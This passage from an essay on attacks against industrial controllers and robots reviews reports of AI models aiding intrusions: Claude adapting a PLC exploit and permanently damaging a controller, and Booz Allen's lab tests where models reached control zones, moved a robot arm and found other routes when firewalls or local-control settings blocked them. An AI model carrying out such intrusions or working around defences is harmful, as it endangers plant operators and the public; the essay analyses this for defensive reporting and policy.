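A short calculation shows how much detection matters. Let *λ* be the number of attacks per robot per year, *N* the number of robot-years observed, and *D* the share of attacks that somebody recognises and reports. The expected number of reports is *λND*. If there are no reports at all, and attacks occur independently, the true rate at the usual 95% confidence level is at most about

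*λ* = 3/(*ND*).

With 10,000 robot-years and perfect detection, the upper limit is 3 attacks a year for every 10,000 robots. If people recognise only 1% of attacks, the limit rises to 300. Nobody knows the value of *D*, so the lack of reports is decent evidence against frequent, spectacular attacks but weak evidence against small ones that look like ordinary mistakes.

### How AI changes the attacker's cost

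Attackers may keep using easy routes partly because attacking embedded devices has required rare skills. Forescout tested how far AI reduces that need. Its researchers had a working exploit for one PLC and wanted to adapt it to a similar PLC from the same manufacturer. They gave Anthropic's Claude the exploit, the second controller's software and a physical controller to test on.

Claude succeeded, but only with a lot of expert help. The researchers corrected false leads, supplied technical details and switched to a more capable model after early attempts failed. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days and cost $535.74 in model fees. When they tried to extend the attack, Claude permanently damaged the controller. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI.

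Cybersecurity Dive also stresses the obstacles that remain for an attacker without such guidance. Even so, an exploit's development cost falls on the attacker only once. If development costs *F* and each use costs *m*, the cost per target for *n* identical controllers is

*F*/*n* + *m*.

Excluding the experts' time, an attacker who spends $536 to target 100 reachable controllers pays $5.36 per controller. If the owners take 90 of them offline, the cost rises to $53.60 for each of the remaining ten. Neither cost would deter a government, but the attacker would have only ten possible targets.

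Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting and defence company, tested a whole intrusion. According to the Greek technology site Infocom, its study of 6 October 2026 used two unnamed leading AI models in an isolated laboratory in Virginia that imitated a factory, with separate network zones, real PLCs, a motor and a robot arm. Operators told the models which parts of the network to examine but gave them no engineering documents. A person had to approve every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect.

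The models met their objectives in all eight scenarios. In one, they went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, they found the robot arm, gained administrator rights and moved it. They also found a supervisory system already logged in to 14 industrial devices, so controlling it gave them a route to all 14.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that in some runs, firewalls, network segmentation and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local-control setting blocked a remote attempt to start the motor. But the models often changed their method or found another route, so these obstacles usually delayed the attack without stopping it.

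The time from breach to control zone is much shorter than the 11 days that attackers spent in the smaller Polish heat plant, but the two aren't directly comparable. The Polish attackers may have waited for a date on which they could strike many sites at once, and the laboratory test began with the outer network already compromised. Still, if attacks become this fast, a security team may have no chance to notice the reconnaissance. A float switch on the water tank would work equally well against fast and slow attacks, as would a local-control setting that can only be changed by turning a switch on the machine.

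Both companies have a commercial interest in these results. Forescout sells security products and uses its report to promote its framework for defending against autonomous attacks. Booz Allen sells industrial security services, and ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen: Frontier AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* describes a product Booz Allen has introduced to mislead AI attackers. The company says that related defences cut such attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests.

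Forescout's report is the more persuasive of the two because it describes failures that weaken its sales message. Booz Allen chose both the test environment and the objectives. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, notes that only independent replication could show how widely Booz Allen's results apply. Infocom adds that Booz Allen itself calls the results preliminary, and that the consequences in a real plant would depend on the plant's equipment and mechanical safeguards.

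Evidence from real intrusions is more limited. Help Net Security, citing the industrial security company Dragos, reports that an attacker used commercial AI against Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a management interface at a water utility as a possible route to the utility's control systems. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached those systems or that the AI created a new exploit. Attackers have also disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days, but nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI.

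So far, AI seems to speed up attacks through familiar routes more than it opens new ones. The models in Booz Allen's laboratory mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as the Polish attackers did. Faster attacks make it more urgent to close unnecessary entry points. Dragos, which sells monitoring products, argues in Process Online's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* that prevention alone will become less effective and that owners also need to detect intruders. The attack on the large Polish heat plant supports this, because detection stopped the attackers after they got past the login.

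### Incident data that would settle the question

Better incident reporting would have to cover failures that nobody has explained yet. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* contrasts the Polish case with the European Union's more limited reporting requirements. The heat plant's owner voluntarily reported the shutdown, only for information, and CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. Without the report, the shutdown might still have been attributed to a contractor's mistake.

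For each incident, investigators would need to record the first entry point, the route to the machinery, the physical result, and whether the owner could have removed the entry point without losing a function the machine needed. An unused VPN belongs in a different category from a camera that a robot needs for steering, even if an attacker could exploit the VPN with just a password and the camera with just a printed note.

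Learned controllers need additional records. A robot should store the raw sensor data from before and after a failure, the model version, the model's commands and any intervention by a monitor. An independent sensor would help show whether the recorded data were false. Copies should go to a system the robot can't erase, because the attackers in Poland destroyed evidence along their route. Investigators could reconstruct the route partly because one router ran older software that kept its event log through a factory reset. Storing video from public places raises privacy problems, so a robot might keep only the minute around each failure.

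Incident counts also need a denominator. Ten attacks through VPNs and one through a camera would suggest that cameras are safer if both were equally common, but not if VPNs were 100 times as common. Regulators would need to know how many devices of each kind are in use, for how many hours, and how many outsiders can reach them.

The most direct way to test whether closing unnecessary entry points reduces risk would be to follow similar sites over several years, some of which had closed theirs. If those sites had fewer intrusions and no increase in other kinds of attack, the closures would have reduced the total risk. If attackers there turned to suppliers, employees or sensors, the closures would have shifted part of the risk to those routes. A study of robots could compare machines with the same model and cameras in fenced halls and in public shops, as long as investigators examined unexplained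 failures equally carefully in both.
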